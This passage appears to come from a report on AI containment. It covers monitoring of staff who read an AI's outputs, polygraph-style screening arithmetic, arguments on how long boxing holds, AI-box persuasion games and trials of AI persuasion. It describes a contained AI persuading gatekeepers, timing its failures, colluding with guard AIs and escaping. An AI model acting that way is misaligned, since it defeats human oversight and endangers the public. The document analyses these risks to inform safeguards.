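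Opinions also change for ordinary reasons, so the laboratory would need to compare its readers with colleagues who do similar work but haven't read the outputs. Suppose the readers' average estimate that the system is safe rises from 40% to 60% in a year, while their colleagues' rises from 40% to 50%. The outputs might then account for ten of the readers' twenty points. But with only ten readers, one person who goes from 10% to 100% raises the average by nine points. Even a real difference doesn't show that anything is wrong, because the outputs may have contained good evidence that the system is safe.

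Every few months, people who have not read the outputs would interview those who have. The interviewers should be unexposed because one who had accepted the same argument would find nothing odd about it. No published proposal covers how to keep them unexposed, and a chemist who has been convinced will want to explain why. The laboratory could restrict her answers much as it would an oracle's, by having her choose from a fixed list: she is more in favour of a network connection than before, less in favour, or unchanged. The interviewer would then learn that her opinion has changed but not why, and anyone who wanted to know why would have to hear the argument and go on the register.

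Interviews reveal only what people are willing to report, so the programme would also review what they do. Reviewers could look at purchases, appointments and votes on safeguards, with the names removed and decisions by unexposed staff mixed in. Turchin wants operators' actions to be formal and to follow codes written in advance, which would make departures easier to see. Decisions that break no rule are harder to assess. One reader's recommendation of a computing equipment supplier means nothing by itself, but if four readers come to favour the same supplier within a year without having discussed it, somebody should look at what they read.

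Readers would then wait before taking positions of power, for instance two years before joining the committee that sets the system's restrictions. Turchin's delays last only for a single exchange or action, so extending them to careers is an inference. The right length depends on how long persuasion lasts, which experiments would need to measure. The wait removes most of the danger if the effects fade. Otherwise it only postpones the problem, although the laboratory may learn in the meantime whether the system's other claims were true.

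The programme's last job would be to trace onward exposure, starting with the chemist's husband and the conference audience. Public health workers can trace an infection because they can usually test for it and it remains the same disease as it spreads. But an argument changes as people retell it, and someone who never met a reader may think of it independently. The laboratory could realistically trace people who received the system's actual words, and perhaps those who heard a detailed account, but not everyone who came to share the opinion. The rule about publication matters most here, because the laboratory would have no list of contacts for an output published in a journal.

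### Ten spies among ten thousand

If the laboratory also had a test for people whom the system had manipulated, how many of those who failed it would actually have been manipulated? The National Research Council worked through a similar problem for espionage, using an imaginary group of 10,000 government employees, including 10 spies.

It assumed a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This was generous, because the median in the Council's collection of laboratory results was 0.86, and the Council thought such studies overestimated how well the polygraph works in practice. Examiners can set the test to be suspicious, so that it catches most spies, or lenient, so that it accuses few loyal employees.

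| Setting | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suspicious | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 |

At the suspicious setting, the test wrongly flags 16% of loyal employees. Because there are 999 loyal employees for every spy, only 8 of the 1,606 people who fail are spies, or about 1 in 200. At the lenient setting, about 1 in 20 of those who fail are spies, but 8 of the 10 spies pass.

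The same arithmetic applies when doctors screen for a rare disease, but they can often follow a poor test with a better one, which may be more expensive or unpleasant. The Council pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up test. It therefore advised agencies that insist on screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for action against an employee.

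Screening fewer people reduces the number of false accusations but doesn't by itself make a failed test better evidence of spying. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department cut its screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007. If 1 in 1,000 of the smaller group were a spy, the suspicious setting would wrongly flag about 400 people out of 2,500, and only about 1 in 200 of those who failed would be spies. That proportion would rise only if spies were more common in the most sensitive jobs, which is plausible because spies want those jobs.

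The laboratory with ten readers is in a different position, because manipulation may be much more common among them than espionage is among government employees. Suppose the system has manipulated one of the ten, and the laboratory has a test as good as the Council's imaginary polygraph. At the suspicious setting, the test has an 80% chance of catching her and wrongly flags between one and two of the other nine on average. A reader who fails has about a 36% chance of being the right one, and investigating two or three people is quite manageable. (A laboratory that expects its system to manipulate one reader in ten should perhaps not be letting people read.)

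False positives become a problem again when the readers pass the system's ideas on to others. If the ten readers have told 1,000 people, and the ideas have harmed 2 of them, the same test would correctly flag one or two people and wrongly flag about 160. Those flagged would include spouses and conference guests who never agreed to take part.

Repeated testing flags more unaffected readers, but it might also catch more manipulated ones. Suppose the laboratory tests its readers every month for two years and each result is independent of the others. At the suspicious setting, an unaffected reader has more than a 98% chance of failing at least once. At the lenient setting, her chance is about 9%, while a manipulated reader, who fails only one test in five, has more than a 99% chance of failing at least once. This high detection rate depends on the results being independent. If a manipulated reader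 passes because the test can't detect anything about her, she will pass all 24 tests.

### When there is nothing to hide

The polygraph works on a spy, so far as it works, because he knows he is a spy and lying about it tends to make him anxious, which affects his heart rate and other things the machine measures. But a chemist who honestly believes that the laboratory should connect the system to the internet wouldn't be lying if she told an examiner that she hadn't betrayed the laboratory.

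If honestly persuaded people react like other truthful employees, they will fail the test at the same rate. Replacing the 10 spies in the Council's figures with 10 such people would mean that the suspicious setting catches one or two of them by chance, instead of 8. The lenient setting would most likely catch none. Better lie detection would not help, because these people aren't lying.

Deterrence fails for the same reason. The Council thought that polygraph programmes might be useful even if they detect few spies, because people who fear exposure may behave better or confess. It noted no evidence that a real polygraph produced more confessions than an inert machine that people believed was real. But deterrence depends on employees knowing that they have something to confess. The chemist thinks she has understood something important, and will probably tell her colleagues about it.

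An exposed employee's openness is also the laboratory's best chance of detecting a change in her opinions. If she isn't hiding anything, the interviewer can ask whether her opinions have changed, and she will probably answer honestly. She may misjudge the cause, and she may not notice a slow change, but comparing her answers with a baseline from before her exposure can help reveal it. The programme might therefore be rather good at finding people whose minds the system has changed, but these methods can't distinguish those it misled from those it taught something true.

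For some questions, other people can make that separation without hearing the argument. If the chemist now believes that compound 41 is safe, an unexposed team can test it. If she believes that a safeguard is useless, the laboratory can ask outside engineers to examine it without showing them what the system wrote. This works when the conclusion can be stated briefly and checked independently, but it works badly for a claim such as "the system deserves our trust", where much of the evidence may be the conversations themselves.

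A simpler response is to bar everyone who reads the system's outputs from decisions about its restrictions, whatever they believe and however they came to believe it. The laboratory could then avoid having to judge whether a reader is right, honest or manipulated. But the unexposed colleagues making the decisions would know much less about the system than the readers do. If those colleagues may hear the readers' evidence first, the system's arguments can still reach them that way.

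### The people under observation

A reader in this programme gives up much of her privacy. Software monitors her mood at work, strangers ask about her opinions for years, and somebody keeps a list of the people she talks to. The Council's review of the polygraph warned that even that much milder form of screening could lower morale and productivity, and drive away people with rare skills, either because a false result had cast suspicion on them or because they feared one. The Council also thought that agencies might face credible complaints that they were infringing civil liberties for too little benefit to security.

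Such a regime may also treat some people worse than others. The Council cited evidence that truthful people may react like liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or if those around them already think they are guilty. Similarly, a chemist who has failed one check could easily become tense and guarded because she knows her colleagues are watching her, and the software would then record a change in her emotions.

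One reply is that she agreed to be monitored. People accept medical checks and limits on their private lives in other dangerous jobs, and the laboratory can explain the terms before she reads anything. This is a reasonable answer for the ten readers if the terms specify how long the monitoring lasts, who sees the records, and how a reader can challenge a finding. But if she later withdraws her consent, she will still have been exposed. The laboratory would then have to choose between ending the monitoring, which a manipulated person might want, and watching her against her will. Her husband never signed anything, so the laboratory probably can't decently do more than ask him to cooperate.

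Dissent is harder to deal with. Suppose the chemist argues that the restrictions are too tight and that patients are dying because of them. She may be repeating something the system planted, or she may have noticed a real mistake. If her managers treat the complaint as a symptom of the system's influence, they can dismiss any criticism from the people who know the system best. They might do so in good faith, but the system might also have influenced the managers themselves, in which case the monitoring programme would help them remove the staff who still object.

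To limit this, the laboratory could adopt the Council's rule that a positive result may start an investigation but never decide its outcome. It could also monitor the managers on the same terms as the chemists, and send objections to unexposed reviewers outside the managers' control, who would judge any part they can check. These reviewers should look for readers who have become too trusting of the existing safeguards as well as those who have become impatient with them, because a system could gain from either change. A programme that investigates only complaints would miss the readers who have become too trusting.

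## Arguments about how long containment can hold

A laboratory that limits its system's answers, screens the people who read them and monitors those people for years must keep doing all three for as long as it runs the system. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that confinement would fail, in reply to Drexler's proposal for confining machines of more than human ability. He asked the reader to imagine being confined to a house, with only a limited data link, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given some years of their own time, the reader could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

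At that speed, the system does a year of thinking in about 32 seconds of its masters' time. If a chemist reads an answer and then takes a ten-minute break, the system has 19 years of thinking time to prepare the next one.

The argument assumes that the AGI can keep thinking between messages, but the laboratory can prevent this because it controls the power supply. If it runs the computer for one second per answer and then stops it, even an AGI that thinks a million times faster than we do gets the equivalent of less than twelve days of human thought per answer. If the laboratory also resets the memory, the AGI has to start planning from scratch each time. This is probably the easiest of the argument's assumptions to remove, but the problems the chemists most want solved may need more thought than these limits allow.

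The argument also depends on thinking time being a substitute for information. A confined system that gets one message a day waits more than 2,700 years of its own time between messages. It can work out everything that follows from what it already knows, but that may not include how a particular manager reacts to flattery. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that in chaotic systems, tiny uncertainties at the scale of atoms grow until nobody can predict the outcome, however intelligent they are. But a swindler can succeed without predicting every word his victim will say, and the system likewise only needs advice that works often enough. If it learned from human writing, it also starts out knowing a great deal about people in general.

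Speed may also be less useful than it sounds. Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run very fast, would add up to any human insight. He called faster thinking alone "weak superhumanity" and expected "strong" superhumanity, which also thinks better, to be a much bigger change. So if no human prisoner could find a way out in ten thousand years, a fast human-like mind might not find one either, but a better mind still could.

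Finally, Vinge's argument works only if the AGI wants to escape and can give advice that its operators will follow without foreseeing the consequences. The counterfactual oracle and the sealed room are meant to remove the desire to escape. Operators can also try to prevent such advice by asking only narrow questions, since it's hard to see how an answer like "yes, compound 41 binds" could help the system get out. The argument is therefore strong against years of open conversation with a system that runs continuously, but much weaker against a restricted oracle. In either case, a laboratory can't use it to estimate how long containment will hold.

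### A small risk, many times over

Turchin approaches the question by counting. He divides the work of an AGI into "ticks", such as one answer from an oracle or one move in a chess game, and supposes that each has some small chance of ending in catastrophe. If that chance is p, and one use doesn't affect the next, containment survives n uses with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

In Turchin's example, each question has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure and the laboratory asks 1,000 questions, so it has about a 90% chance of getting through all of them safely. A self-driving car needs to be far more reliable than that, because it makes decisions every second for millions of hours. Turchin thinks people may need only a limited number of answers from an AGI, so several fairly fragile safeguards together might be enough.

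But the number of uses, n, grows quickly. If the six chemists each ask five questions per working day, they reach 1,000 uses in about seven weeks. They reach 10,000 in less than a year and a half, and by then the chance that containment has held is 37%.

The risk per use may grow too, because the laboratory will presumably improve its system. Turchin thinks that people could run an oracle with an IQ of 100 a billion times without any danger that it would take over the world, whereas one with an IQ of 1,000 would be unsafe to run even once. (He admits that IQ isn't really a measure that stretches so far.) Suppose that p starts at 1 in 10,000 and doubles every 1,000 uses:

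| Uses so far | Chance of survival if p stays the same | Chance of survival if p doubles every 1,000 uses |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 2,000 | 82% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 74% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 67% | 22% |
| 5,000 | 61% | 5% |

Better safeguards delay failure much less when p is rising. Suppose the laboratory makes every use ten times safer, so that p starts at 1 in 100,000. If p stays the same, containment reaches an even chance of having failed after about 69,000 uses instead of about 6,900. If p doubles every 1,000 uses, it reaches that point after about 6,100 uses instead of about 3,000.

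All these figures are invented and would be hard for the laboratory to replace with real ones. The arithmetic is the same as for checking a sample of an oracle's answers. After 1,000 uses without an accident, the laboratory could conclude only that p, the chance of an accident per use, is probably below 3 in 1,000, thirty times the figure in Turchin's example. To conclude that p is probably below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 uses without an accident. If p were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of completing that many uses without an accident would be only 5%.

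A good record is even weaker evidence of safety if the system can choose when to fail. It might behave perfectly for 5,000 uses because it is waiting for a particular manager to take charge. The laboratory may also not notice that p has risen. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by the American research organisation RAND, finds no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control.

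The formula also assumes that each use starts afresh. Resetting the system nearly achieves this for the machine, but the chemists still remember its earlier answers. After 2,000 answers, most of them excellent, they are likely to trust the next one more than they trusted the first.

Turchin advises using the AGI as rarely as possible. For instance, the laboratory could ask it once for an ordinary program that searches for life-extending drugs, and then run that program as often as it likes. That cuts thousands of uses of the AGI to one. But a program is a much longer message than the name of a molecule, and it keeps acting after the AGI has stopped, so this one use probably has a much higher p. The laboratory would need people who can read the program well enough to know what it does.

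### Layers that fail together

Turchin models his plan on nuclear power stations. He wants a system that is safe by design, alarms that detect when it turns against its owners, barriers around it, and emergency measures for stopping it if it escapes. He lists more than fifty ideas for these layers. He hopes that enough independent ones would give a fairly high chance of containing a human-level system, but he doesn't expect them to contain a superintelligence.

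When layers of containment are independent, their probabilities of failure multiply, as they do with gatekeepers who must all agree. If three layers each fail one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand.

In a reactor, the safety layers can be close to independent, because getting past one layer doesn't help neutrons get past the next. When detectors register too many neutrons, cadmium rods drop into the core, and if the rods don't stop the reaction, pumps add water.

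The laboratory's system can learn, and every layer of its containment may have the same weakness, because each relies on a person the system could persuade in writing. An engineer maintains the sandbox, a chemist reads the answers, a manager decides about the network connection, and somebody investigates the alarms. If the system finds a convincing argument that it is safe and that people are dying because it is confined, the same argument could get it past all four.

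Suppose there is a 2% chance that the system has such an argument, in which case all three layers fail. Otherwise they fail independently, one time in ten each, as before. The chance that all three fail is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

which is about twenty times higher than when the layers were fully independent. A fourth layer of the same kind hardly helps, because the total can never fall below 2%. And once the first layer has failed, the chance that the other two fail as well is about 18%, compared with 1% for independent layers. The laboratory should therefore treat any breach as evidence against the safeguards that are still standing, and stop work instead of relying on them.

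To restore some independence, the laboratory needs layers of containment that would fail for different reasons. A time-locked door may have a mechanical fault, but persuasion can't open it early. An alarm that cuts the power automatically has the same advantage over one that leaves a tired engineer to decide what to do.

Turchin has high hopes for alarms that detect what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the "treacherous turn", the moment when a system starts to work against its owners. Because a system cannot hide its thoughts before it decides to, the decision itself may be visible for a short time, though Turchin concedes that this could be as short as a millisecond. He also notes that people cannot read what happens inside most neural networks, so for those systems the alarms remain more of a research goal than a safeguard.

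The laboratory might also use other AI systems to guard the first one. *Option control*, an essay on keeping AI systems from being able to seize power, warns that if only superintelligent guards can hold a superintelligent prisoner, the guards and the prisoner could coordinate to take over, and that it may be hard to stop them from coordinating. It adds that the outlook is bleak even if each guard acts independently. Weaker guards, built by different people in different ways, would be less likely to fail together, but they might not understand what they were guarding.

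### No test for every program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues prove in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal publication 2021) that no perfect test for harm can exist. With such a test, the laboratory could check every program the system might execute, allow only the harmless ones, and stop worrying about probabilities.

They start from the halting problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a perfect harm test would be such a procedure:

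1. Suppose there is a test, Harm(R, D), that always gives the right answer to whether running program R on input D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and build a new program called HaltHarm. It first runs T on I, sealed off from the world. If T ever stops, HaltHarm then does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T stops, and does none if T runs forever.
4. So by applying the harm test to HaltHarm, anyone could find out whether T stops. Since T can be any program, this would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The harm test cannot exist.

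For example, T might search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes. HaltHarm would then poison somebody if T found one. To know whether this program is dangerous, the laboratory would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent system could run any program and that at least one thing it can do is harmful. They define containment as stopping the system whenever its actions would harm people and allowing it to act otherwise. Since nobody can always tell whether its actions would harm people, they conclude that containment is impossible to compute.

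The proof is correct, but it concerns a test that must work for every possible program. The laboratory has only one system to deal with, and a problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases. Alfonseca and colleagues' own comparison, with "busy beavers", illustrates this. These are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping, and no procedure can identify them all. When the paper appeared, nobody had settled the behaviour of about forty programs with only five internal states, but an online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024.

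Their definition of containment is also stricter than the laboratory needs, because it requires the test to let every harmless action through. The chemists could accept a test that sometimes answers "not sure", as long as the laboratory then blocked the action, though they would lose some good drugs that way. They could also avoid the halting problem by setting a time limit, since they can find out whether a program stops within an hour by running it, sealed off, for an hour. And some safeguards don't depend on prediction, just as a locked gate keeps a bull in a field without anyone having to decide what the bull would do outside.

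Alfonseca and colleagues concede that billions of programs run on phones every day without any proof that they are safe, and that people are confident for practical purposes that nothing terrible will happen. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence that adapts as it learns. Engineers can prove some programs safe, such as those that schedule trains, but only by restricting what the programs may do, and Alfonseca and colleagues think such restrictions would make a system useless for problems like epidemics. This is a fair point about a system acting freely in the world, but it applies less to an oracle that names one compound from a list.

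Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the mathematics on different grounds. Rice's theorem, which Alfonseca and colleagues also cite, extends Turing's result to any non-trivial property of what a program computes. Fox points out that containment also depends on how the program does the computation. For example, two programs may always give the same answers even though one briefly writes a secret into its memory, where somebody could read it, before erasing it. The theorem doesn't cover differences of that kind, so Fox considers it an open question whether a procedure could recognise contained machines. His objection doesn't affect the four steps above, which don't use Rice's theorem. He still suspects that containment is undecidable, partly because a machine that handles only permitted information could talk a person into reprogramming it.

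### Limits that intelligence cannot change

A much more hopeful argument also starts from fundamental limits, but from those that apply to the AI. In the RAND paper *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesize that humans can. However intelligent a system is, it has to obey the laws of physics, information theory and computation, so engineers could build safeguards on those laws, as they already do in computer security. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want safeguards that make every attack slow, expensive and likely to attract attention, though they do not promise perfect protection.

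In their example, an AI called AIvan tries to read a message from Alice to Bob. As AIvan becomes more capable, progressing from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob add protection. They take their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals, and switch to codes designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once.

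The one-time pad shows that a safeguard can hold however intelligent the attacker is. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the name of one compound from a catalogue of about a million, which takes 20 bits. They already share a key of 20 random bits, and she flips each bit of her message where the key has a 1. For every compound in the catalogue, exactly one key would have produced the 20 bits that AIvan intercepts, so he can do no better than guess, however long he thinks.

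Critics of arguments from computational limits cast doubt on codes that rely on hard problems, but not on the one-time pad, which gives AIvan nothing to solve. According to *10 quick takes about AGI*, a theorem that a type of problem is hard concerns methods that solve every case, so it doesn't rule out a shortcut for the particular case that matters. This is the same objection made to Alfonseca and colleagues' proof, now used against containment rather than for it, and it is equally fair. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that arguments from computational limits overlook extra resources and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring.

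In the laboratory, however, the system usually writes the message and the chemist has to read it, so encryption cannot protect her from the message's contents. It can protect secrets that the laboratory wants to keep from the system, such as a code that opens the network room. Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest schemes that split such a secret among several people. For example, two managers could each hold a string, with the strings yielding the code only when combined. A system that persuaded one manager to reveal a string would still not have the code. This prevents a single gatekeeper from acting without authorisation, at least for doors that need the code.

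Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat the people involved in containment as "side channels", ways around a safeguard that leave the safeguard intact. They argue that persuasion is uncertain and that a system risks detection whenever it tries. A critical commentary, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, describes this as the stronger part of the paper. It quotes the claim that AIvan's chance of getting past several people in series can become "vanishingly small", but expresses uncertainty about whether this is true. As with any layered defence, the claim depends on the layers failing independently of one another.

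The commentary is harsher about the physical measures because people have already defeated many of them. The Stuxnet computer worm reached machines in an Iranian nuclear plant that were not connected to the internet. A metal cage that blocks radio waves can't stop somebody from carrying a message out. Isolation can fail, but a contained system would find it harder to escape than Stuxnet found it to get in, because skilled people outside the plant were working to get Stuxnet in. The system would first have to recruit such people while the laboratory read its messages.

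The commentary also notes that the RAND paper calls for repeated, thorough reassessments of security, which could take years. If the system improves within months, each assessment will be out of date by the time it is finished. In the repeated-use model, p would double several times during a single assessment.

### Pressure from outside

A laboratory might contain its system well and then give up containment because others don't use it. Vinge expected that rules strict enough to make a system safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so human competition would favour the more dangerous kind. Suppose a rival laboratory lets its chemists talk freely with their system and announces a new drug. The two managers could respond by asking more questions (which raises n), allowing longer answers (which raises p) or dropping the two-week wait before anyone acts on advice (which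 removes a layer).

They would feel a similar pressure if containment were going well. Suppose the system has already found a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year, and the staff believe that looser rules would bring the next such drug a year earlier. Each year that caution delays a drug then appears to mean 10,000 more deaths. The managers must weigh those deaths against a risk that they can't measure and that has not yet materialised. Patients and investors will make the same calculation. Any of these people could favour looser rules without having been manipulated, and for all anyone knows they may be right.

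It would help if all developers accepted the same restrictions, but it is uncertain whether they will. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) expects the race between the United States and China to intensify as AGI comes closer. Some strategists hope that each country will hold back for fear that the other would sabotage its AI projects. The RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that this threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) report in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* that the effectiveness of the available legal measures remains uncertain.

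Theft could bring about the same result even without competition. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that it may be impossible, without government help, to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Whoever stole them could run the system without the locked building or the screened chemists.

One laboratory's success at containment is not enough to keep the world safe. If five laboratories each have an independent 90% chance of containing their systems, the chance that all five succeed is 59%. If a sixth doesn't try to contain its system, the other five's precautions do nothing to contain it. Turchin therefore calls boxing a local solution, which cannot make AI safe globally.

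The alternative is to protect whatever an escaped system might attack. The RAND paper's approach is mainly to defend infrastructure. According to the commentary on the paper, the great attraction of this approach is that safeguards around a power station would work against any AI system, whoever built it and whatever its owners wanted. But the commentary also expresses doubt that anyone could protect enough weapons, water supplies and vehicles in time. In a separate paper on stopping an AI that has already spread around the world, Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable.

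### Holding out until something better exists

Most of these arguments are against relying on containment forever, but Babcock and colleagues want it only until researchers can build systems that don't need it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater likewise value defences that give people time to observe, respond and adapt. On this view, a container that will certainly fail in ten years is good enough if the laboratory needs it for only two.

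The repeated-use model supports this. Suppose the laboratory needs 3,000 uses to learn how to make its system trustworthy, with p starting at 1 in 10,000 and doubling every 1,000 uses. Its chance of succeeding is then 50%. Halving the risk of every use raises that chance to 70%. Learning the same things in 1,500 uses instead raises it to 82%, because the laboratory avoids the later, more dangerous uses. Planning the research well could therefore help more than strengthening the containment.

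The laboratory's choice of questions matters, because questions about drugs use up the same supply of safe uses as questions about safety but do not help it develop a trustworthy system. Yet answers about how to make AI systems safe are the hardest for people to check, and the system may have an interest in misleading them. A more cautious plan is to study how the system behaves and leave the conclusions to people. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* points to the need for even earlier work, since people must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives.

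Delay could even make things worse. If containment is bound to fail and the system becomes more capable every month, a later failure releases a more dangerous system. A laboratory with weak safeguards might have had a small accident early on and learned from it. This objection is serious if the laboratory keeps improving its system while its safety research stands still, but much weaker if it stops improving the system during the delay. Turchin similarly proposes keeping an AGI below the level at which it could break out, much as engineers hold a reactor at a steady power.

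A laboratory can keep p from doubling by holding its system at a fixed level, but it cannot make its rivals do the same. If its safety research will take two years and a competitor will release a similar system in nine months, the laboratory has only nine months to do that research, even if its own container would have lasted for decades.

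## Experiments on persuading gatekeepers and the public

The laboratory would have to guess how likely a contained system is to talk a manager into letting it out, but two kinds of evidence could inform that guess. Some people have acted out the situation, with one of them playing the AI. Researchers have also measured how far real AI systems change the minds of paid volunteers, usually on questions unrelated to containment.

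### The AI-box games

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, kept hearing that nobody would release a boxed AI if they had firmly decided not to. He offered to test this by playing the AI in a private online chat. The other player, the gatekeeper, could resolve in advance never to release him, and would get $10 for holding out, or $20 in the second game.

After two games, Yudkowsky wrote down rules for repeating the test. The gatekeeper must talk to the AI player for at least two hours, but may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character. The AI player may lie but may not offer real rewards or make real threats. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and willingly releases the AI, so tricking someone into typing the right words doesn't count. Neither player may reveal anything except the result unless both agree. Yudkowsky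 wanted this secrecy because he expected people who read a winning argument to say it wouldn't have worked on them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky played the AI, and his first two gatekeepers both released him. People then began to offer him thousands of dollars to play, and he played three more games for larger stakes. He won the first and lost the next two, which makes three releases in five games. He then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

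Others have had mixed results too. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI, after losing an earlier game. Tuxedage then received many invitations to play, accepted the two highest bidders and lost to both. One of those games ran for two and a half hours and about 13,000 words, with $300 for playing and $750 for a win. After one more win as the AI, Tuxedage had won three games and lost three, counting both roles. Even so, Tuxedage thinks gatekeepers should win by default, and could name only one other player besides Yudkowsky who had won as the AI.

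Some of the gatekeepers who lost had been certain that they would win. One of them, datawitch, describes such a game in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. At first, datawitch saw no point in playing because the result seemed so obvious. The AI player was a housemate, and no money was at stake. About four hours later, datawitch released the AI and was left exhausted.

Yudkowsky calls his own results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and the laboratory can't use them to estimate how often its managers would give in. Even with randomly chosen gatekeepers, three releases in five games would fit a true rate of anything from about 15% to 95%, and he didn't choose his at random. After the first two games, his stated policy was to play only people who recommended boxing and said they couldn't imagine an AI persuading them. He made exceptions for the three later gatekeepers, who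 offered large sums and struck him as more curious than convinced. Tuxedage's gatekeepers paid to play, and one of them wanted to find out what kind of argument could work. There may also be many unreported games in which the gatekeeper won easily. One reader of datawitch's account had won such a game and wondered how many others had never written theirs up.

A gatekeeper who gives in also loses very little. The one person who released Yudkowsky in a game for larger stakes later said he had tried not to care about the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a serious reason to win. A real manager would have a very serious reason to keep the AI contained, but would also have reasons to release it that no player had, for example if the AI could cure the manager's sick daughter.

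The rules also remove most of the safeguards that a laboratory would use. The gatekeeper decides alone and may not consult friends or even an imaginary committee. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. The AI player also makes up the result of any test the gatekeeper runs. Yudkowsky chose these limits to test one narrow claim, that nobody could persuade a person who had made up their mind. He suggested committees as a variant for others to try.

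The missing week may matter a good deal. The gatekeeper who released Tuxedage was unsure afterwards whether the decision was right, and concluded after more thought that it was not. They described being persuaded as a phase that lasted quite a while. If a laboratory makes its managers wait two weeks before they act, some of these phases will end before the wait is over.

In another game, the gatekeeper behaved like a government office. The AI player's proposals turned out to be illegal or to need somebody's approval, and everything took three times as long as it should have. The gatekeeper won because nobody had formally opened the box. By then, however, the AI player had access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals, and the gatekeeper had released nanobots designed by the AI player into the atmosphere. The rules therefore make the games a poor test of whether a system could get what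 it wants while staying contained.

It is still striking that a human ever won against gatekeepers who only had to keep typing "no" for two hours. datawitch points out that a real gatekeeper would face a far more capable opponent, perhaps in eight-hour shifts every day, and regards the wins as at least weak evidence that such an opponent would succeed.

That seems right if the wins were genuine, but the secrecy makes this hard to check. Another reader objected that a gatekeeper might have taken a private bribe, or given in to make other people worry about AI. They suggested that a trusted outsider could read the conversation and report only whether this had happened. Somebody read the log of the game that Tuxedage won as the AI, and confirmed that both players had kept to the rules. Publishing everything has the drawback that Yudkowsky predicted. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*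 (pinkgothic, 2015) described a game openly, and one reader replied that they would never have done what the gatekeeper did. That reader may have been fooling themselves, or the gatekeeper may have given in too easily.

The games give a laboratory good reason to distrust a lone gatekeeper who says that nothing could change their mind, but they are much less useful for judging a group of managers who can check claims and take their time.

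### AI against debaters and fundraisers

Controlled trials have much better methods, but they test something easier than persuading someone to release a contained AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding trials so far, four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 typed conversations. The researchers published their main analysis plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

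In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, talked to a randomly assigned partner for around 14 minutes, and rated it again. The partner was a human persuader, an AI persuader, or an AI system that chatted about something neutral. Participants were not told whether their partner was human. A persuader's effect is the difference between the final ratings of the people they talked to and those of the people who had the neutral chat, after adjusting for initial ratings.

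The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, and debaters who had competed at world championships. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems moved people by about 14 points, and the debaters by about 6 points less. No individual debater or layperson did better than the AI. Professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, moved people by 6.9 points, also about 6 points less than the AI.

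The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at key moments. The coached debaters still finished about 4 points behind.

A contained system needs somebody to act, not just to change their opinion, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by nearly 7p and the AI raised it by 21p. So AI persuasion can change what people do, at least when it costs them a few pence. The experiment provides little evidence of how people would respond when the stakes are much higher, as they would be for a chemist who could lose her career for plugging in a forbidden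 network cable.

Earlier systems did less well. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a test with more than 3,800 people in which spoken conversations with AI had 65% of the effect of conversations with humans. In *This House Debates AI*, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2% of its 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. However, raters in that study judged who had argued better, and no one measured whether the raters had changed their own minds.

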